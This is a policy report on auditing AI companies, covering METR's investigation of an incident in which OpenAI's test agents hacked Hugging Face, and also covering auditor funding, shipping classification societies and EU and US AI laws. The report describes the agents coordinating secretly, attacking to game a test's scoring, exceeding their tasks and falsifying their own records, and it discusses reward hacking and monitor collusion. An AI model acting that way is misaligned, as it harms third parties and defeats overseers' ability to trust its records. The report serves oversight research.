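Kalkar and colleagues borrow another check from forensic science, where laboratories can test analysts by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work. For AI, the supervisor might give an evaluator a model with a planted flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. They would also limit each approval to particular kinds of work, so that a firm approved to assess classroom tutors could not use that approval to assess cyberattack abilities.

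Auditors may also need some legal protection, since a developer could sue a much smaller firm over an honest but damaging finding. But a law that shielded both the developer and the auditor might leave the victims of an accident with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour narrow protection for auditors who follow accepted practice.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer and usually examined a model only once. Exceptions included British and American government testers, who had found problems that developers fixed before release, and METR, which had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and in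 October it reviewed one section of Anthropic's latest risk report.

METR's investigation of OpenAI gives the fullest public picture of what an outside investigator can learn. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered it.

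OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the terms and results. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their seven agreed questions were mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

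OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so locking away the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

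The investigators also had to check whether they had enough of the evidence. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one. They then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. Other auditors could use the same method whenever a company chooses which records to hand over.

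METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Some agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot, but could not rule out other tampering that it had failed to detect.

The agreement also excluded some of the most important questions: whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, whether its own investigation was sound, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI investigated the last question itself. It found that some models had been rewarded in training after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have reinforced the habit, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such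 an unflattering finding. But METR did not check it, and a developer needs to know what caused the behaviour to prevent it from happening again.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, because many were millions of words long. METR relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model's summaries sometimes took the viewpoint of the agents under review, and one did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

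OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, and it limited METR to thirty direct extracts from the models' reasoning. METR stated that the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Auditors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

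The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. They could notice problems while a model was still in development, instead of having to reconstruct events weeks later as METR did.

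Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Accenture's size could help with the shortage of evaluators, but the firm also earns money by advising businesses on AI. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law already places a similar restriction on accountants.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make it normal for developers to set the terms of independent evaluation. They consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague, and they report that disputes over publication already threaten evaluators' independence. Under their proposal, the company and a supervisory body would receive the full report, and a regulator or court would see it if the company had to correct something. The public would get a standard statement of what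 the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. An arbitrator could have protected OpenAI's trade secrets in the METR report without leaving the decision to OpenAI.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Brundage and colleagues include interviews at every level of audit. At level 1, auditors ask key staff who is responsible for what. At level 2, they speak to people in several departments to learn whether decisions follow the written policy. METR found that the OpenAI researchers it met were forthcoming and helped it understand how the company had put together the transcripts.

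A company can have good reasons to punish employees who handle secrets carelessly, even when they share them with an auditor. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may share and through which channels. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

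### Who should pay?

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it, even if the fee for an audit does not depend on the result. Accountants sometimes treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Auditors of frontier AI companies would find it hard to stay below that threshold. If one firm audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide about 17% of its income.

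METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. For the July investigation, however, it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Donations can support a few investigations like this, but probably not regular audits of every frontier developer.

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen group of about half the factories, they made several changes at once:

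- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

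The researchers assigned factories to the new system at random, which avoids the selection problems in studies of Responsible Care. However, they introduced the main changes together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that received the reports and could punish factories. Honest audits of AI companies might have much less effect if only the companies' own directors received the reports.

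The central pool would be the easiest arrangement for an AI body to copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pool. Developers would pay fees based on the work involved, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a friendlier one. Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. American drug companies already pay fees that fund the government's review of their medicines.

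A voluntary body such as the Standards Authority could run a similar pool by contract, though a member that disliked its auditor might leave. Cost should not be an obstacle. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate, level 2 audits of six companies would cost at least about $6 million, and repeating one audit in five would add about $1.2 million.

Random assignment would be harder to copy because few people can assess biological weapons risks or have permission to handle the most sensitive information, but the body could draw at random from a short list of qualified firms. Repeating an auditor's work is feasible if the company keeps an exact copy of the model and its settings. Bonuses for accuracy should probably wait until there is a measure of model safety as reliable as remeasuring a chimney's emissions.

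### Laws that license auditors and laws that require audits

By October 2026, several American states had passed laws on AI auditors. Some of these laws provide for auditors to be approved or registered but don't require any developer to hire one. The table gives each measure's status as Kalkar and colleagues report it.

| Measure | Status | Rules for auditors | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
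| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) that show expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | The state may choose up to five IVOs for a pilot | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
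| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, not law | IVOs would need a licence through the Commerce Department | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

California's approach could give buyers and insurers a list of credible evaluators, but developers with something to hide can decline to be evaluated. Connecticut adds an incentive by letting a company that passes verification use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. The value of that evidence should depend on how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone else worse off.

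Illinois has the opposite gap. It requires audits, but Kalkar and colleagues do not identify an authority that will approve the auditors. Two developers could therefore hire firms of very different quality and both claim to have complied. Illinois could narrow the gap by accepting only auditors that California or another competent authority has approved.

The FRONTIER AI Act would combine licensing with compulsory audits nationwide. Two audits a year would suit the pace of AI development better than one. But unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. A separate federal discussion draft from June would have CAISI license IVOs to assess frontier models. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws.

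### Harms in use and models with open weights

Illinois and both federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of the harm people encounter. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and still give a schoolchild bad lessons or help an agency wrongly refuse someone's benefits. They propose that an evaluator with experience in AI and education examine a tutoring product as schools use it, and share versions of the findings suited to teachers and parents.

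Such an evaluator would need information from the company that built the product as well as from the schools. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data, which delayed their work. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share what evaluators need, with suitable security.

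There is still a good case for auditing developers first. Many products rely on the same few models, so fixing a flaw in one model can protect many users. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a product audit is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. They expect specialised checks in hospitals, banks and other settings to complement audits of developers.

Models with openly released weights are harder to cover, and Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for closed models. Anyone can download open weights and test them without the developer's permission, which makes part of an auditor's job easier. But after release, the auditor cannot see who is running the model or how they have changed it. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None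 is adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself, and further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards. An auditor should therefore test an open model before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private, and should test it with those safeguards removed.

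## Ship classification societies and international safety treaties

Independent auditors of AI companies are new, but shipping has relied on private inspectors for more than 250 years. These inspectors work for classification societies, which write technical rules for ships, check that ships meet them and issue certificates. Treaties give many of these certificates legal force abroad. For example, an American society can inspect a ship in China on behalf of the Bahamas, and a European port will normally accept the result.

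### From a coffee house to an international association

In 1760, marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to have ships assessed independently, because they had to decide whether to cover ships they knew little about. According to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022), the committee's early register graded each hull A, E, I, O or U, and its equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, which is where the expression "A1" comes from. According to the University of Oxford, many of the insurers sat on the committee, so the people running the register stood to lose money if its grades were too generous.

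Today a ship is either "in class" or "out of class". Before a new ship enters service, a classification society reviews its design, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the factories that make key parts, and attends the sea trials. Afterwards it inspects the ship regularly. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), for example, carries out a survey every year, a fuller one halfway through a five-year cycle, and the most thorough one at the end, when surveyors use ultrasound to measure how much steel has corroded.

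Annual surveys cover only a sample of the ship, focusing on the places most likely to rust or crack. Between visits, the society depends on the owner to maintain the ship and report damage. IACS stresses that a class certificate confirms compliance with the society's rules and is not a warranty that the ship is safe.

A 1930 convention on how heavily ships could be loaded urged classification societies to make their strength standards more uniform. Seven leading societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in Hamburg in 1968. The United Nations' shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), gave it consultative status a year later. IACS members agree on common requirements, which each adds to its own rules, and must follow a shared quality scheme. No member may be controlled by shipowners or shipbuilders. More than 50 organisations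 offer classification, but not all meet the IACS definition of a classification society.

### How a private certificate gains force abroad

A society's work acquires international force in four steps:

1. Treaties set the duties. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the country where a ship is registered, its flag state, responsible for the ship's safety. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets technical requirements. It also tells ships to follow the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a society that the flag state recognises, or equivalent national standards.
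2. The flag state must have its ships surveyed and certify that they comply.
3. Many flag states lack the staff or expertise, so SOLAS lets them authorise a society to do this work. The society is then a "recognised organisation" and answers to the flag state.
4. Other countries accept the certificate, but their officers may board the ship in port. If they have clear grounds to doubt that the ship matches its papers, they can inspect it more closely and detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults.

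A society therefore often both classifies a ship under a contract with the owner and certifies it under the treaties on behalf of the flag state. Surveyors usually do both jobs in one visit. If an IACS member suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it informs the flag state and publishes the decision. The flag state then generally cancels the related treaty certificates.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the shipowner chooses and pays the society. An owner who finds one society too demanding can take the ship, and the fees, to another. Flag states also compete for ships, so an owner may be able to choose both a lenient society and a flag state that supervises it lightly.

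### The *Erika*

The Maltese-registered tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil aboard. The Italian society RINA had renewed the ship's class certificate the month before, despite notes of substantial corrosion in a ballast tank, which holds seawater to keep a ship stable. According to the insurer ITIC, experts appointed by the French courts concluded that corrosion had made the structure around the No. 2 ballast tanks collapse, and that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion that year.

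*Erika Process*, the law firm Blank Rome's summary of the 2010 appeal judgment, states that the owner knew of the corrosion, the manager had been told the ship needed important repairs, and RINA's inspector was familiar with its poor condition. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Savarese blames Rina* reports that the owner, Giuseppe Savarese, blamed the society, saying, "I paid Rina to verify that my ship was in proper condition."

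RINA argued that French courts could not try it because it had certified the ship on behalf of Malta and so shared Malta's immunity as a foreign state. The appeal court accepted that such work could carry immunity but held that RINA had waived it, partly by participating actively in the early proceedings. France's highest criminal court agreed in 2012.

RINA's other defence rested on the international convention on oil pollution, which directs compensation claims to the shipowner and protects people who perform services for the ship unless they act recklessly. The court held that a classification society could use this protection but that RINA had lost it through recklessness. It upheld RINA's conviction for pollution and its liability for damages, alongside other defendants. La Mattina (2016) objects in *Judicial Developments in the Erika Case* that the French courts seemed intent on finding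 more parties to pay and did not fully assess whether RINA's conduct had caused the accident.

### The *Prestige*

Two months after the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed stricter rules for old tankers and said the leading societies needed to impose them immediately. It wanted yearly inspections inside ballast tanks, two surveyors at major surveys, and an assessment of metal fatigue, which its own computer program could provide. The other societies rejected some of the proposals and postponed or weakened others. ABS did not adopt any of them on its own. Doing so would have made its service more expensive, and owners were free to switch to another society.

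ABS had classed the tanker *Prestige*, registered in the Bahamas, since its launch in 1976. The ship's last major survey, in China, ended on 19 May 2001, and no more than one surveyor was present at any time. A rule requiring two took effect six weeks later. In October 2001, after investigating an accident to another tanker, ABS concluded that surveyors should also check tanks used for both cargo and ballast every year. That change had not taken effect when ABS carried out the last annual survey of the *Prestige* in May 2002, and the surveyor did not inspect the tank where Spain believes the fatal failure began.

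The ship's structure failed on 13 November 2002. The ship sank six days later, and it spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil, which reached Spain, France and Portugal. Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion, alleging recklessness. The appeal court dismissed the case in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (Judge Livingston, 2012). It found too little evidence of recklessness, so it did not decide whether a classification society owes any duty to a coastal country.

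Spain argued that ABS should have required the fatigue assessment. Livingston replied that no classification society then used such a program when surveying existing ships, and that following industry custom counted strongly in ABS's favour, though it did not settle the matter. Societies that are slow to agree on a better standard may therefore also delay being held to it in court. AI developers that set their own norms could benefit from the same kind of delay.

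France sued ABS in its own courts. In 2019 France's highest court ruled that a classification society may claim a flag state's immunity for certificates it issues on that state's behalf, but not for classification work it does for an owner, according to a summary in the CML CMI Database. In February 2025 a court in Bordeaux nevertheless dismissed the claim because France had sued more than six years after the accident. It dismissed a similar claim by the international oil pollution fund for the same reason. France and the fund have both appealed, according to IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

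Spanish courts put the losses at €1.44 billion, while the international compensation system had only €171.5 million for the whole accident. Lawsuits thus did little to make ABS pay for any mistakes, and more than two decades later the French courts had not considered whether it had made any. Victims may find it somewhat easier to sue in future. Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* reports that in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let survivors and bereaved families sue RINA in Italy over a ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people.

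### Inspecting the inspectors

The European Union now supervises the societies directly. A society needs the European Commission's recognition before it can certify ships for an EU country. *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which tightened rules from 1994, requires the Commission to assess each recognised society at least every two years. The Commission may also visit the society's branches and inspect ships at random, including ships under construction.

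The European Commission can fine a classification society for serious or repeated failures or for worsening performance, and can withdraw its recognition. EU law caps the fines at 5% of the society's average yearly turnover from the relevant work. A society that earned €500 million a year from this work would risk at most €25 million, which is small compared with the damage from the *Prestige* oil spill. Losing recognition would cost far more, because the society could no longer certify ships for any EU country.

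The regulation also called for an international code, and the IMO adopted one in 2013. The code, which became mandatory in 2015, sets out minimum criteria for recognised organisations and how flag states should oversee them. An international code matters because many ships fly the flags of countries outside the EU.

Port inspections provide a further check, and their results are public. Maritime authorities from 27 countries in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 from their ports, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). For each detention, they record whether a recognised organisation was responsible for any of the faults. The table shows six societies' records for 2023 to 2025.

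| Society | Inspections | Detentions for faults linked to the society | Share | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

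A small society could look bad because of one or two unlucky detentions, so the Paris MoU allows for chance. A society gets a low rating if its detentions exceed this limit:

limit = N × p + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × p × (1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections and p is the acceptable detention rate, set at 2% for societies. For 273 inspections, 2% is about 5.5 detentions. The rest of the formula adds about 4.3, which brings the limit to 10 after rounding. The Bulgarian society had 11, so it received a low rating. But the ratings partly reflect the ships each society attracts, since a society with many old cargo ships will probably have more detentions than an equally careful one with new tankers.

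The Paris MoU's published ratings of classification societies give ports, insurers and customers a reason to distrust a lenient society's certificate, which makes switching to that society less attractive. The Paris MoU also rates flag states, and only ships from well-rated flags can qualify as low-risk and so face fewer inspections. An owner can therefore save time and money by choosing a stricter flag.

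There is little good evidence on how far these measures have changed behaviour. The Tokyo MoU, a similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific, takes a falling accident rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate as proof that its inspections work, according to IAPH's *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the Tokyo MoU is judging its own work, and both rates could also fall because owners replace old ships.

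Recent European figures are less encouraging. The share of inspections that ended in detention rose from about 3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2025. The Paris MoU also reports a measurable decline in the quality of certain recognised organisations, and more ships with fraudulent certificates or "false flags" (claims to a registration they do not have). Some substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, so its inspectors never board them.

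### What a port inspection of AI would examine

Foreign governments can accept a classification society's certificate without trusting the society completely. They know which treaty requirements the certificate covers and which government is responsible for it, and they can inspect the ship themselves and look up how often the society's previous certificates proved unreliable. They also have a reason to accept one another's certificates, because they want foreign ports to accept their own ships.

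The last reason is weaker for AI because most countries have no frontier developer whose certificates they need other countries to accept. Their main leverage is access to their customers. The equivalent of a port inspection would therefore take place in the country where a company offers a model, and the inspector would first need to confirm that local customers are using the model named on the certificate. The inspector could compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a model's weights that change if the weights change. But a company could supply the right fingerprint and serve a different model, so the inspector would also need a trustworthy way to link the fingerprint to the model that is running.

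Inspectors would next test the model in use. They could attack its safeguards with hidden questions, in the local language and with the tools local customers give it. They could also read the log of changes and incidents since certification. Port officers can ask a ship's crew to run a fire drill, and an AI inspector could likewise ask staff to show how quickly they can withdraw a model or stop a misbehaving agent. If inspectors had serious doubts, they would be justified in demanding training and test records and suspending the service until the company had fixed the problem.

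Few countries could afford to do all this alone, but they could share the work and the results, as members of the Paris MoU do. Inspectors would still miss a model that a company uses only internally, much as a port officer may miss corrosion deep inside a tank. They also could not stop people from downloading models with open weights. For those models, as for ships that never call at a port, the developer's home country would have to do most of the checking.

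## Industry norms that governments have written into law

Shipping treaties require shipowners to follow technical rules written by private classification societies. Governments also adopt private rules in other industries, usually because the people who know a technology best work for the companies that make it. If AI companies agree on a guideline, governments may later make it a legal duty for those companies and their competitors.

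### How a private rule gains legal force

A government can write an industry norm into law most directly by naming a private text and requiring people to follow it. Many American states and cities do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes. That is why, in the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel conduit packed a meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the code. Once they had won the vote, building inspectors had grounds to reject plastic conduit.

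A law can also leave a private standard optional and reward companies that use it. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A manufacturer that uses another method has to prove that the method is good enough. A regulator can also approve a code of practice and accept a company's adherence to it as evidence that the company is obeying the law, as the EU has done for general-purpose AI.

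Large customers can enforce a private rule by refusing to buy from suppliers that ignore it, as California's public universities do when they buy synthetic DNA.

Courts may also use industry practice to decide whether a company took reasonable care. The classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm and had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owners liable even though few tug owners then supplied radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Courts still give industry custom considerable weight, as they did when Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping over the *Prestige*.

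OpenAI made a similar argument after California sued it in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A company spokesperson said the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so the court will consider more than what a reasonable laboratory would have done. The state also makes an allegation that has little to do with common practice. It says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

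### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. The EU relies on harmonised standards for the detail.

In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Its request covered ten subjects, including risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee called JTC 21 prepares each draft and sends it to national standards bodies for comments and a vote, a stage called the Enquiry. The national bodies normally vote again on the final text before CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission then checks the substance of the standard against the Act, as the Commission's *General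 FAQ* explains. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

The Commission can therefore refuse to recognise a weak standard. But it decides at the end of the process, when companies have been waiting for years. A refusal would leave them with no standard to follow, so the Commission may be reluctant to refuse.

National standards bodies send delegations to JTC 21, and the experts come from companies, consultancies, universities and public agencies. Groups that represent consumers and workers can take part but do not vote. Employers usually pay for their experts' time, which favours companies that can spare a specialist for several years. In January 2025, a complainant whose case later went to the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on how transparent CEN and CENELEC have to be and how varied the committee's experts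 were. Both questions matter more for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one, because a harmonised standard carries legal weight in 27 countries.

The committee was supposed to finish by April 2025 but was far from done by then. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons. The subject was complex and the timetable was already tight. JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it had to reach consensus. It also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because they did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

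In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to publish standards faster. If the Enquiry on a draft is positive, they skip the formal vote and publish it. They address any comments from the Enquiry in the next version, which the committee starts preparing immediately. This saves months, but a real weakness that a critic finds during the Enquiry may still be published and stay in the standard until the next version.

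Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286, the standard on quality management, to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had three weeks between the standard's adoption and their legal deadline.

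The EU instead passed an amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay was sensible for companies that could not yet tell what the law required, but it also meant that the law was held up by 16 months partly because a private committee was late with its standards. The Act does let the Commission write its own "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing, though it would need enough technical staff to do so.

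### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle its AI work. A company has to assess risks, decide what to do about them, monitor the results, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certifier can examine the system and issue a certificate. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates covering some of their services.

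The standard does not set a test that a model must pass. Suppose a company's written procedure says that a committee must review the results of biological tests before each release. The committee sees that the model gives novices substantial help, records its reasons for accepting the risk and approves the release. The certifier could still find that everyone followed the procedure. A certificate is fair evidence that someone is responsible for safety and that the company keeps records, which would help a later auditor, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. Studies of certification in the chemical industry give reason for caution, since audits of management systems there had no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

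This is also why ISO/IEC 42001 could not simply become a European harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights from particular products. EN 18286 covers similar topics but ties the management system to the Act's requirements.

American legislators have been more willing to give the international standard legal weight. Colorado's AI law, as first enacted in 2024, gave a company a defence in court if it found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Under such a law, a certificate could help a company whose system had harmed someone, even though the certifier had never tested the system.

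### The European code of practice

The harmonised standards are mainly for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the EU has used a code of practice, which it finished much sooner than the standards. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting groups. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders took part in the consultation. Disagreements among them delayed publication by two months, to 10 July 2025.

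The code has three chapters. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced ones. Signatories to the safety and security chapter send the AI Office a framework describing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and the code specifies what this framework must contain.

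Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does. According to the European Commission, the same applies to the subjects of any chapter a company leaves out, so xAI has to show separately that it complies on transparency and copyright.

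Signing gives a company some certainty about what the regulator will look for, because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code. The Commission also promises them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". The code offers a way to demonstrate compliance, but its legal benefit is weaker than that of a harmonised standard because it does not create a presumption of compliance. The law firm Bristows notes that, for the first year, the AI Office undertook not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they failed to carry out everything immediately. It would assume good faith and help them reach full compliance.

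On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

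The right to examine a model is at least as important as the fines, and none of the joint pledges that AI companies have made to governments gives officials that right. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and has opened a secure channel for employees to report violations. It still has to develop the skill to find dangerous abilities that a company has missed or hidden, and a regulator with a small staff may in practice rely on the documents that signatories send it.

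### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, as the leading companies were already doing voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write a framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must also comply with that framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

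Suppose an industry association publishes a voluntary guideline that developers should repeat their biological tests whenever they give a model new software tools. If a developer copies the guideline into its framework, skipping a repeat test could then cost it $1 million, even though no legislator voted on how often to test for biological risks. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is an obvious candidate for copying, since the Forum writes that "consensus is emerging" on several of the dangers a framework should include.

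The law makes companies describe their approach to best practices but does not order them to adopt any particular one, so a developer that dislikes the guideline can leave it out. Companies' lawyers will probably recognize that vague promises carry less legal risk than specific ones. Promising to "stop deployment if the model scores above 20% on this test" is riskier than promising to "consider appropriate safeguards", because a prosecutor can more easily prove that the company broke the first promise. Even for fairly precise promises, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

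Companies can also change their promises. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. So it could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version, and tell the public up to a month later. Having to justify the change in writing restrains developers somewhat, because journalists and rivals will read the explanation, but no official has to approve the change.

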